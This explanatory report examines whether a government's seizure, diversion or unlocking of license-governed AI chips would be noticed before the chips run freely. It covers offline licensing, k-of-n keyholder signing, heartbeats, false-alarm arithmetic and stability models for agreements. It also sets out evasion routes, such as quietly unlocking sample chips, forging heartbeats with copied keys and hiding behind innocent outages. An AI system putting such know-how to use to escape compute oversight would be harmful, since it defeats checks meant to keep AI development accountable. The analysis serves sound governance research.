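# Whether a government's seizure or unlocking of governed AI chips would be noticed in time

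## Governed AI chips and how a government could free them

A governed chip is an AI accelerator (a specialized processor for training and running AI models) that works at full capacity only while it holds a valid license or obeys rules set by outside parties. The license is a cryptographically signed permission that lasts for a set time or a set amount of work. Researchers have proposed such chips as a way to enforce export controls and to let rival states hold one another to agreed limits on AI development. Rival states would be unlikely to trust any single party to issue the licenses, so some proposals divide the job among several keyholders (people, firms or states whose signatures, alone or together, make a license valid). The chips are still located in a particular country, whose police and army can reach them.

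In a hypothetical case, a data center holds 50,000 governed chips, and a license for any of them needs signatures from three of five keyholders, each in a different country. Soldiers of the host country seize the site and send the staff home. The government then controls the power, cooling, network and chips, but not the signatures. The chips keep running until their current licenses expire, then stop unless the government has by then found a way around the license or forced enough keyholders to sign.

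Circumvention here means any act that lets a government use governed chips without the required consent. The delay window is the time from the start of an attempt until enough chips run freely to matter. The notice time is the time from the same start until outsiders have seen a first sign of the attempt, confirmed it and made it public. If the notice time is shorter than the delay window, other states can still respond while most of the chips are useless to the government that took them. The length of the delay window depends on the government's method and how many chips it needs.

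### How a license works

The most detailed public description of the basic mechanism comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. The idea, which goes by the name offline licensing, came from two earlier groups of researchers. Petrie worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software stored on the device. "Offline" means that the chip needs no network connection. Its owner can ask for licenses by email and load the files by hand. The cycle runs like this:

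1. The owner reads the device ID of each chip and sends it to the keyholders with a request. They may also ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for.
2. Keyholders who approve sign a small file. It contains the ID of the one chip it applies to, a license number and an allowance of work.
3. When the chip starts up, or uses up its previous allowance, it looks in its memory for a license and tests it. The device ID must match, the license number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must make sense, and the signature must fit the keyholders' public key, which is part of the firmware.
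4. If the license passes, the chip permanently records the number, so that the same file cannot work twice. It then runs normally while a meter counts the allowance down.
5. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it puts out an error message and does no computing.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The license would last about 588,000 seconds, or a little under seven days, if the chip ran continuously at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second.

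This is a work-limited license. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. A time-limited license would instead name a date after which the chip stops. The chip would then need a clock that its owner cannot set back and a power supply that keeps the clock running while the machine is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes real-time clocks and a secure power source among the components that such mechanisms may need.

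The choice between time-limited and work-limited licenses matters a good deal after a seizure. Time-limited licenses expire on a date that the keyholders know, whether the chips are on or off. Work-limited licenses stay valid until they are used, so a government that finds unused license files along with the chips can save them for the computing it cares about most. Petrie anticipates this stockpiling and suggests that before issuing more licenses, keyholders ask for attestation, a signed statement from the chip, which an outsider can check, that it has used up its earlier ones. In the minimal design, whatever is left of a license already in use disappears when the chip loses power, so if the soldiers in the invented case accidentally cut the electricity during the raid, the government would lose the remainder of those licenses.

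The regular renewal requests that short licenses require also serve as a heartbeat, a recurring message showing that a chip is present and working as agreed. A missed heartbeat is a reason to ask questions, though a power cut can also cause one.

### How many keyholders must sign

Anyone who obtains the private key used to sign licenses can make them at will. To protect against this, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, to sign each license. Cryptographers call this k-of-n signing, where any k of n keyholders can together issue a license.

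With 3-of-5 signing, any three of the five keyholders can issue a license (ten possible combinations). If the host government in the invented case is one of the five, it needs two more signatures. If two keyholders lose their keys or stop answering, the other three can keep every data center running. Stopping the licenses takes three refusals, which leave fewer than three willing signers (in general, n − k + 1 refusals for k-of-n signing).

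Raising k, the number of signatures required, makes coercion harder but accidental shutdown easier. With five keyholders, Petrie's two-thirds threshold would round up to four signatures, so two refusals would halt the chips. Under 5-of-5, any single keyholder could halt everyone's chips. A government that fears such a shutdown has a reason to prepare in advance to free its chips, so 5-of-5 could also lead to the most determined attempts to defeat the rule.

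The firmware design also depends on the manufacturer's signing key, because the chip runs any firmware the manufacturer has signed. That firmware contains both the license check and the public key used in it. Petrie notes that someone who steals the signing key, or who gets an employee to build in a back door, could make modified firmware look legitimate. In effect, the manufacturer's key alone is enough to bypass the 3-of-5 rule, and the manufacturer is subject to the laws of its home country.

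### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious design tries to address both the manufacturer's privileged position and the soldiers' physical access. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read everything that goes in or out, encrypt and sign the chip's output, and block work that breaks a rule. A rule might require a license, cap the computing that goes into one AI model, or require the chip to prove it is near a trusted landmark. The design also allows different parties to control changes to the rules, from the owner alone up to a quorum of states. The hardware and software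 would be open source, so that no state would have to rely on the manufacturer's account of what they do.

An attempt to open the enclosure would trigger a circuit that erases the secrets on both processors, including the private key with which the device signs its statements. Without that key, the device can no longer produce a valid attestation. The missing attestation is a kind of tamper evidence, meaning a physical or electronic trace that someone has opened or altered the device. The AI chip may still work after the keys are erased, so a government that wants computing power and does not care about proving anything to anyone could still use it. The circuit could prevent this by also blowing a large number of microscopic fuses so that the chip never works again, but Petrie and colleagues treat that step as optional.

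The design also keeps the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This protects owners from sabotage, but it also means that foreign keyholders who learn of a seizure cannot use the circuit to destroy the chips. They can only withhold what the chips will need later, which in this design means regular firmware updates and any licenses. The guarantee processor could block a chip that has missed its update deadline. The report gives three months as an example interval, which the rule-setters could shorten. With a three-month interval and no shorter license, chips seized the day after an update could work for almost three months, but only within the existing rules.

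It is unclear how much of this would withstand a determined state. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, still list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Tamper-proof chips are the aim, but "tamper-resistant" is a safer term for anything engineers could build soon.

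### Five routes of circumvention

Open seizure means taking physical or legal control of the chips or the site that houses them. A government can do this with soldiers, a court order or a nationalization decree. Seizure does not itself free the chips, but it gives the government time and undisturbed access to them. The drawback for the government is that it has to act more or less in public.

A government could avoid that drawback by quietly unlocking chips it already holds on site, which means disabling or defeating their license requirement. The data center would keep running and most of its chips would send their renewal requests on schedule, which would help hide technicians' work on the rest. Petrie concedes that the firmware-only design is open to physical attack, but thinks that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.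 The expense would do little to stop a state, but having to succeed thousands of times, with some chips lost along the way, would be a greater obstacle.

In diversion, the government moves governed chips to an undeclared site. The chips still need licenses there, so someone has to either keep filing false requests for them or unlock them. Petrie points out that an inspector who finds chips missing can have their licenses stopped. This route has the most real precedent, since O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion of ordinary AI chips to countries under export controls.

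A government could free the chips without touching the hardware by threatening the people who hold the signing keys, ordering a firm under its jurisdiction to sign, or stealing the keys. The resulting licenses would pass every check in the cycle above, and there would be no broken seals or missed renewals to notice. Under 3-of-5 signing, a government that holds one key would need two more, presumably from abroad, and each attempt to get one adds people who could disclose it. A government could also pressure the manufacturer to sign altered firmware, which may require the cooperation of only one company.

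Designers worry most about a flaw that frees many chips at once. Physical work has to be repeated on every chip, but a software flaw, once found, can be used on tens of thousands of chips with little extra effort. Petrie warns that a single faulty firmware release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips that never received a later one. The fix is an update that also blocks any return to the old version, but a government holding the chips can refuse to install it. The update deadline in the flexible design partly addresses this, provided the flaw does not also disable the deadline.

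A government could also combine these methods, and the order affects what outsiders see. It might lawfully buy a few governed chips, spend a year learning to unlock them in its own laboratory, and send soldiers to seize more only once the method works. The attempt would then begin in the laboratory, and most of the delay window would be over before outsiders saw the seizure.

### What exists in late 2026

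No multi-keyholder licensing system for AI chips is known to be in wide use, though some of the parts are already on the market. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, documents that its H100 checks the manufacturer's signature on firmware before starting and rejects older versions. Petrie inferred from this that the H100 could support offline licensing, though it was unclear how much secure memory it had left for recording used licenses. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version about six, and a sturdier version in new hardware two to four years. These were one designer's forecasts, made without access to the chips' internal designs. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were still urging that research begin toward a production-ready device for the flexible guarantees.

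Monitoring software has moved faster. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on November 30, 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer firms that rent out AI computing, to use the tool. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI accelerator) and estimates their location from server data and signal delay. A signal in optical fiber travels roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that returns within one millisecond cannot have come by fiber from more than about 100 kilometers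 away.

The tool has limits for catching a seizure. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and that CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. If soldiers took over a building, its location would not change, and chips diverted across a city could also escape the check. The tool as described also monitors chips without requiring anyone's signature for them to run.

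American law is also moving toward tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and accepts periodic on-site audits and location signals as possible mechanisms. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move things out beforehand. This objection applies more strongly to a government than to a smuggler.

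The act is close to passing but is not yet law. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put it and two other chip bills into the annual defense bill. According to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*, this was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders, but the defense bill itself still has to be voted on. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia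 did not respond to requests to confirm this.

Reuters reported that Foster's original proposal would have had regulators write rules for tracking chips and for keeping them from starting up without a valid export license. The act now before Congress deals with tracking, while licensing is still only a plan. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require an advanced GPU to have a verified license before it could connect. A single government issues an export license, so a system built on such licenses would have no foreign keyholders who could refuse to sign if that government took the chips.

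## How quickly detection must come

The notice time has three parts, and together they have to fit inside the delay window:

time to first sign + time to confirm + time to publish < delay window

The time left for a response is the delay window minus the notice time. If that leaves 16 days and sanctions would take 20 to arrange, the warning comes before the window closes but four days too late to have sanctions ready by then.

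The table below works this out for three delay windows and two hypothetical attempts. In the open seizure, outsiders see a sign after 2 days, confirm it in 7 more and publish 5 days later, for a notice time of 14 days. In the concealed attempt, the same steps take 60, 20 and 10 days, for a notice time of 90 days.

| Delay window | Open seizure (notice time 14 days) | Concealed attempt (notice time 90 days) |
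|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 11 days too late | 87 days too late |
| 30 days | 16 days left | 60 days too late |
| 180 days | 166 days left | 90 days left |

With a 3-day window, other governments would have to act on an unconfirmed sign, probably under a plan agreed beforehand. Keyholders can move faster because a private suspicion is enough for them to refuse to sign new licenses. But their refusal only keeps the lock in place, which is little help if the seizing government is about to break it. With a 30-day window, spending an extra week checking the evidence of an open seizure would use up almost half the time left to respond.

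*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar test to a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. Detecting a secret advance and putting a response into effect must together take less time than the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. In the paper's illustrative scenario, that catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, because the follower's stock of computing power keeps growing while the leader's AI stands still. Detection that takes ten months would therefore leave two months for a response at the start of the pause, but would come too late a year into it.

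Gan measures the time a follower needs to catch up once its chips start computing, which is roughly when the delay window ends. Other states that miss that deadline may therefore still have months before they lose their lead. In Gan's scenario, a leader that pauses for 36 months and is overtaken in that time still reaches the most advanced AI first after restarting. These figures describe a whole national AI program, though, so they are of little use for estimating what one seized data center could do.

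### How long tamper protection would hold

No published measurement shows how long tamper protection on an AI chip would hold against a state, partly because there is little to test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness and puts hardware off-switches among those that still need research and lack working prototypes. Tamper protections exist for other devices, but much of the research behind them concerns low-power hardware such as smart cards. O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has tested these protections extensively on AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts.

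The closest products on sale are cryptographic coprocessors, small security computers that guard secret keys. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. The lack of public breaks is weak evidence about states, since a state that had broken one would have good reason to keep it secret. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost an attacker.

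The only published resistance time comes from a calculation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which shuts off a necessary piece of circuitry unless it receives a license. In one variant, a block holds 10,000 secret bits, and a valid license must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. An attacker who had kept five years of licenses would know about half the secret bits, and so would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a new license. That takes roughly 2<sup>25</sup>, or 33.6 million, tries. If the block allows one try a second, the guessing takes a little over a year.

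This covers only guessing, which a laboratory would not need to do if it could read the bits directly or rewire the circuit around the block. But a correct guess would produce only one license, and Petrie suggests monthly licenses for this variant. The design's main target is a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. Petrie calls a state openly unlocking chips in its possession the "ambitious" threat model.

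Ansari's assessment is more encouraging about physical attacks. State laboratories can cut and rewire circuits with a focused ion beam, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The greater danger is a back door that someone inserts during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. No costing backs up the word "implausible", and a government that expects a decisive military advantage might pay a price that no company would. Still, the number of chips clearly matters. Once a state has a working method, the remaining delay is roughly:

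chips needed ÷ chips unlocked per day

Petrie's design is meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so the threshold here is 10,000. Fifty teams that each free ten chips a day would reach it in 20 days. At one chip per team per day, they would need 200 days. A software flaw that works on every chip could free all 10,000 in a day. The same seizure could therefore produce a window near any of the three in the table, depending on the method.

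Chips that destroy themselves when opened would also slow the work. If four out of five were destroyed, the teams attempting ten chips a day each would have to go through 50,000 chips to unlock 10,000, which would take 100 days instead of 20. A government with 50,000 chips, as in the earlier hypothetical case, would still reach its target.

### Preparation on sample chips

These figures leave out the laboratory work a state can do on a few chips before it seizes the rest. That work may be the longest part of the effort.

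Suppose a government's engineers spend 365 days learning to unlock 20 sample chips. Soldiers then seize a data center, and the engineers unlock 10,000 chips there in 20 days. The delay window, counted from the start of the laboratory work, is 385 days. If outsiders learn of the seizure a day after it happens, take 7 days to confirm it and 5 to publish, the notice time is 378 days. That leaves them 7 days to respond. Only the last 20 days of the attempt, about 5 percent of the total, were visible from outside.

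A state could obtain samples without buying them by reporting working chips as broken or lost. To make this harder, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and that each chip log when it was switched off so that inspectors could ask about the gaps.

Random inspection is much less likely to catch tampering with a few chips than with many. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one device in 1,000 at the factory, and calculate that this would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. At the same rate, inspectors would have about a 2 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20 chips in the laboratory.

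If each generation of AI chips fixes the flaws of the last, a secret method of unlocking them goes out of date and attackers have to start again. O'Gara and colleagues assume that chips last about three years or that a new generation arrives every two. A state that spent a year developing its method might have only one more year to use it on the newest chips, though it would still work on the older ones already in the state's data centers.

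### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem and assume that preparation is already complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, bases its deadlines for detection on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the necessary plants exist, that the state has already tested its processes (on dummy components, for example) and that the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are ready.

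According to the 2001 edition of the agency's safeguards glossary, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The timeliness goals that follow from this help determine how often inspectors visit:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
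| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals closely follow the conversion times, except for the most dangerous material. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have bomb parts in 10 days, almost three weeks before the one-month goal ran out. The actual gap is a little smaller, because the IAEA's definition of conversion time in the 2022 edition excludes moving the material and assembling the weapon. The 2001 edition also allows longer goals in states where the agency has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

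The agency also sets a threshold amount of material, called a significant quantity. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, roughly what a state might need to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. A rule for governed chips could likewise set a threshold number of chips and measure the time allowed for detection from the seizure, assuming the unlocking method already works. In the example above, the deadline would be 20 days after the seizure.

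The nuclear deadlines cover only detection by the agency itself. Persuading other governments or publishing the finding takes additional time. If confirmation takes 7 days and publication 5, the first sign must come within 8 days to meet a 20-day deadline for the whole process.

### When a secret attempt would pay

Fast detection can also discourage a state from trying, because it limits the lead the state could build up unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie show this with a model of two major states that have agreed to limits on AI. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly defect. If one discovers that the other has defected, it abandons the limits too, and the two race. The model uses these quantities:

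- U(C) is the value to a state of both sides keeping to the agreement, which the model sets at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, on the same scale.
- P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race counts as 0, and so does catastrophe. A state that defects can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than the 1 it gets by cooperating:

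U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie give an example with U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1. Multiplying 1.5 by 1 − 0.1 gives 1.35, so the agreement is stable if P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74. A state would need almost three-to-one odds of winning before defection looked worthwhile.

Detection speed affects P(W|D). If the other side notices at once, the race starts roughly level and the probability stays near 0.5. The longer the defector works unnoticed, the larger its lead. If prompt detection keeps P(W|D) at 0.6 and a six-month delay raises it to 0.8 (both invented figures), the expected value of defecting rises from 0.81 to 1.08, and a stable agreement becomes unstable. Aarne and Petrie offer no way to convert days of delay into P(W|D), so their model can't be used to judge whether a notice time of 14 days is short enough.

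The result also depends heavily on U(W). If U(W) is 2 and P(doom) is still 0.1, the limit on P(W|D) falls to 0.56, and even a small head start could make defection worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 as a compromise between states that mostly want to keep what they have and states that want as much as they can get. They based P(doom) on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reasoned that an uncoordinated race would be riskier.

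They concede that treating defeat by a rival as being as bad as catastrophe is unrealistic and can make defection look less tempting than it is. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their example would drop from 0.74 to 0.68.

With a high enough risk of catastrophe, the model makes cooperation stable however slow detection is. To find that point, assume the worst case, in which the defector is certain to win and P(W|D) = 1. The condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to:

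P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

When U(W) is 1.5, the threshold is one third. Aarne and Petrie's report gives the threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from its own condition and is presumably a slip. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. At 1.5, the printed formula gives two thirds. At 4, it gives 0.25 instead of 0.75. A state sure of winning would still have reason to defect at a P(doom) of 0.3, which is above the printed threshold, because it could expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8.

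Even the corrected threshold is probably too reassuring. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with an overwhelming lead could give up some of it to proceed more carefully, which would lower P(doom) and make defection attractive again.

In Gan's model, with illustrative payoffs, a 32 percent chance of a public finding within the response window is enough to make cheating unattractive. If the window is 30 days and findings arrive at random at a steady average rate, the average wait for a finding could be as long as 78 days and still meet that threshold. But a state that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. Cutting that to 10 percent would require an average wait of about 13 days.

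### Rivals still bound by chip rules

How quickly a state can respond to a rival's cheating depends partly on the kind of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, as Aarne and Petrie describe it, chips help states prove what they are doing but do not stop them from doing anything else. A state that catches its rival cheating can therefore stop following the agreed limits the same day. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves enforce the rules, as governed chips do. If one state frees its chips, its rival's chips remain restricted until the rival finds its own way to unlock them or gets enough keyholders to approve new rules. The cheating state's lead grows in the meantime. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification-based agreements would probably be more stable.

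They accept that relying on chips that only report would be dangerous if breaking the rules for a short time could give a state a decisive advantage. But they argue that with verification in near real time, the state would have to complete the decisive move within perhaps hours, and in April 2025 they did not find that plausible.

The argument works only if the rival state can also confirm the report and respond within hours. If detection takes 14 days, the cheating state has that long to act before its rival notices. If the rival then needs 30 days to free its own chips, the cheating state has a 44-day head start.

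The number of keyholders who must sign an update could shorten or lengthen that wait. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had bypassed the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign updates for everyone else's. If only three of the five keyholders must sign, the other four could approve new rules without it. If all five must sign, its refusal would keep the old rules in force, and its rivals' chips would stop working when their current licenses ran out.

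## Missed license renewals and other signals from the chips

The notice times of 14 and 90 days used above assumed that outsiders would see a first sign 2 days into an open seizure and 60 days into a concealed attempt. Whether a sign could come that early depends first on the chips and the devices around them. The owner of a governed chip has to keep requesting licenses from outsiders, so outsiders could notice if a seizure interrupted the requests. Other devices in or around the chips could also provide warnings.

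| Signal | What triggers it | Who receives it first | How soon | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed renewal | No request arrives when one is due | Keyholders | Up to one license length | Power cut, network failure, clerical error |
| Failed attestation | The chip cannot sign, or signs that its software has changed | Whoever asked for the statement | At the next request | Dead chip, botched update |
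| Failed location check | A reply comes too late or not at all | Operator of the timing servers | At the next check | Congested or rerouted traffic, authorized move |
| Tamper alarm | A sensor detects someone opening the enclosure | Usually nobody until an attestation fails | At the next request | Faulty sensor, rough handling |
| Unexplained power-off period | The chip records a shutdown | Inspectors | At the next inspection | Maintenance, spare machines, lack of work |
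| Dark camera | The video feed stops | Whoever watches the feed | Seconds to minutes | Power cut, network failure, broken camera |

A long power cut could by itself produce five of the six signals, all except the tamper alarm. Several signals arriving together are therefore weaker evidence of a seizure than they may seem.

### License length and the wait for silence

Suppose that licenses at a site last L days, that all its chips renew on the same date, and that soldiers seize the site on a date unrelated to the renewals. If the chips then stop requesting renewals, the first missed request is equally likely to fall at any time in the L days after the seizure, so on average it comes L/2 days after the seizure.

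The table below shows this calculation for four license lengths. It adds the 7 days for confirmation and 5 days for publication from the earlier case of open seizure, and compares the total with a 30-day delay window.

| License length | Average wait for the first miss | Longest wait | Chance of publication within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 1 day | 100% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 100% |
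| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 60% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 20% |

The first missed renewal has to come within 18 days of the raid to leave 12 days for confirmation and publication. With 30-day licenses, that happens in 18 cases out of 30. The averages alone would make the chances look better, because 15 + 12 is 27 days, which seems just in time.

Keyholders could notice missed renewals sooner, without shortening the licenses, by giving each chip its own renewal date. A site with 50,000 chips on 30-day licenses would then send about 1,667 requests a day, or 69 an hour, so a gap of a few hours would be noticeable. The chips would still run until their own licenses expired, 15 days later on average. Petrie also wants each chip to be able to store several licenses, so that renewals do not interrupt its work. With one 30-day spare per chip, keyholders would still expect a request from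 each chip every 30 days, but a seized chip could run for 45 days on average.

Shorter licenses also use more of the chip's memory. In Petrie's design, the chip records each used license in a permanent memory made of tiny fuses, which may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each license takes one bit and the chip works for three years, each license would have to last at least 11 days with 100 bits, or 37 days with 30 bits. For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie proposes that the chip generate a request containing random data at start-up, which the regulator then signs. The random data prevent the owner from reusing an old approval, so the chip does not need to record which licenses it has used, and daily renewals become possible.

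Another option is to keep monthly licenses and have each chip send a separate signed heartbeat every day. Each heartbeat would need to include something the chip could not have known in advance, such as a random number the keyholders sent out that morning. Otherwise a government could have its chips sign a year's worth of heartbeats, then open the chips and send one heartbeat each day.

### Idle chips and chips that keep renewing

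Work-limited licenses have no fixed renewal date, because a chip that does no work uses none of its allowance. Petrie's sample license lasts just under seven days on a chip that runs nonstop. If the meter counted only busy time, a chip busy for a tenth of the time would need a new license every 68 days, and a chip that stayed switched off would never need one. A government could therefore seize the site and leave the chips off while its engineers prepared, and the lack of renewal requests would look to the keyholders as if the owner had run out of work.

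Some chips normally sit idle. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, a company that manages AI clusters, describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 63 servers, three of which were spares. A daily heartbeat signal, sent whether or not the chips were in use, would make such machines visible, but they would have to stay powered on.

A government can also avoid missed renewals by continuing to request them. Soldiers could order the staff to file the usual requests, and keyholders who hadn't heard about the raid would keep signing. In the quieter case, where engineers study 20 sample chips in a laboratory, the chips that still worked would renew as before, and any that the engineers destroyed would seem to have had a hardware failure. If the engineers managed to copy a chip's private key, an ordinary computer could sign normal-looking heartbeats for that chip indefinitely.

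Requests that come too early could also be informative. Petrie suggests putting several meters on each chip and discarding the rest of the license if their readings disagree. Someone who interfered with one meter would need a new license days before the keyholders expected to issue one. But in the minimal design a power cut also wipes out the rest of the license, so a single early request would be weak evidence of interference.

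### False alarms

Keyholders who raised an alarm at every missed message would soon find that nobody listened. Take 1,000 sites that each send one heartbeat a day, with a 1 percent chance on any given day that some innocent fault stops it. About ten sites would miss each day. If the alarm goes off only after three misses in a row, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that a given site completes such a run on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Across all the sites, that gives:

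1,000 sites × 365 days × 0.01³ = 0.365 false alarms a year

That is about one every 2.7 years. Other alarm rules give these results for the same sites:

| Misses in a row before an alarm | False alarms a year | Average time from seizure to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,650 | 0.5 days |
| 2 | 37 | 1.5 days |
| 3 | 0.37 | 2.5 days |
| 4 | 0.004 | 3.5 days |

Requiring one more missed renewal before raising an alarm delays the alarm by a day and cuts false alarms by a factor of 100. On these numbers, raising it after three misses looks like a good rule, except where the delay window is only 3 days, because an alarm after 2.5 days would leave almost no time to act.

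Real failures often last for days, so misses on consecutive days are not independent and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Suppose each site has one three-day network or power failure every ten years. These failures would add only 0.08 percentage points to the daily miss rate, leaving it close to 1 percent, but each would set off the alarm. Across 1,000 sites, there would be 100 false alarms a year instead of 0.37.

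If a seizure silenced one of the 1,000 sites every ten years, about one alarm in five would come from a seizure under the independent model, compared with about one in 1,000 with the three-day failures included.

Neighboring sites can also fail together. In June 2016, severe weather knocked out a regional substation near Sydney, and several Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers lost utility power at once. At one of them, backup power did not work as designed and many machines went down. If 20 governed sites shared a grid and lost power for three days, keyholders would receive 20 alarms on the same day, just as they would if a government seized every site in the region. Checking whether unrelated businesses nearby had also lost power would help keyholders tell the two apart, unless the government had cut the region's power itself to provide an excuse.

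Monitoring sometimes fails while the machines are fine. AWS (2026) reports that on November 11, 2026, health data for part of its Tokyo region went missing or arrived late during the first three hours of a fault that lasted almost six. Machines that were already running carried on normally during that time, and AWS advised customers to judge their health from the customers' own data. AWS's alarms have a separate state for insufficient data, and customers decide in advance whether that state should set off an alert. Keyholders would have to make the same decision about missing heartbeats, because if missing data never set off an alert, a government could escape notice by cutting the chips' network connection.

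### How often chips fall silent by accident

One way to tell a seizure from ordinary breakdowns is to count how many chips at a site have stopped sending signals. A raid could cut off all 50,000 at once, while hardware faults would stop a few at a time. The best public data on those faults come from companies that train large AI models. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) gives figures for a recurring training job at Meta, and Lablup provides figures of its own alongside older ones from Meta.

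| Measured on | What the operator counted | Rate per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 training, reported in 2024 (up to 16,384 chips) | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 3.8, assuming eight chips per server |
| Lablup's cluster, late 2025 (504 chips) | 17 failures in 55 days | 4.9 |
| Meta's later job, reported in 2026 (about 32,000 chips) | Training interruptions | 2.3 |

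These rates overstate how many chips go silent. The chips in a training job work in lockstep, so one fault can halt all of them, though nearly all could still respond to a heartbeat request. In Meta's later job, trouble with the chips' memory was the most common cause of interruptions, at 23 percent.

Lablup's data allow a closer estimate. In two of the 17 failures, operators could not reach the machine at all, a rate of about 0.6 per 1,000 servers per day. Two events are a very small sample, but Meta's later job suggests a similar rate. About 23 percent of that job's interruptions, or 0.5 per 1,000 servers per day, had causes that could plausibly cut off a whole server: maintenance, reboots, operating-system faults, network faults and cooling problems. At either rate, a site with 50,000 chips in 6,250 servers would lose contact with three or four servers a day, or fewer than 30 chips.

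Most chips that went offline because of a failure would soon be back. In Lablup's cluster, the median downtime after a failure was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Nearly all such failures would end before triggering an alarm set to go off after three missed daily heartbeats.

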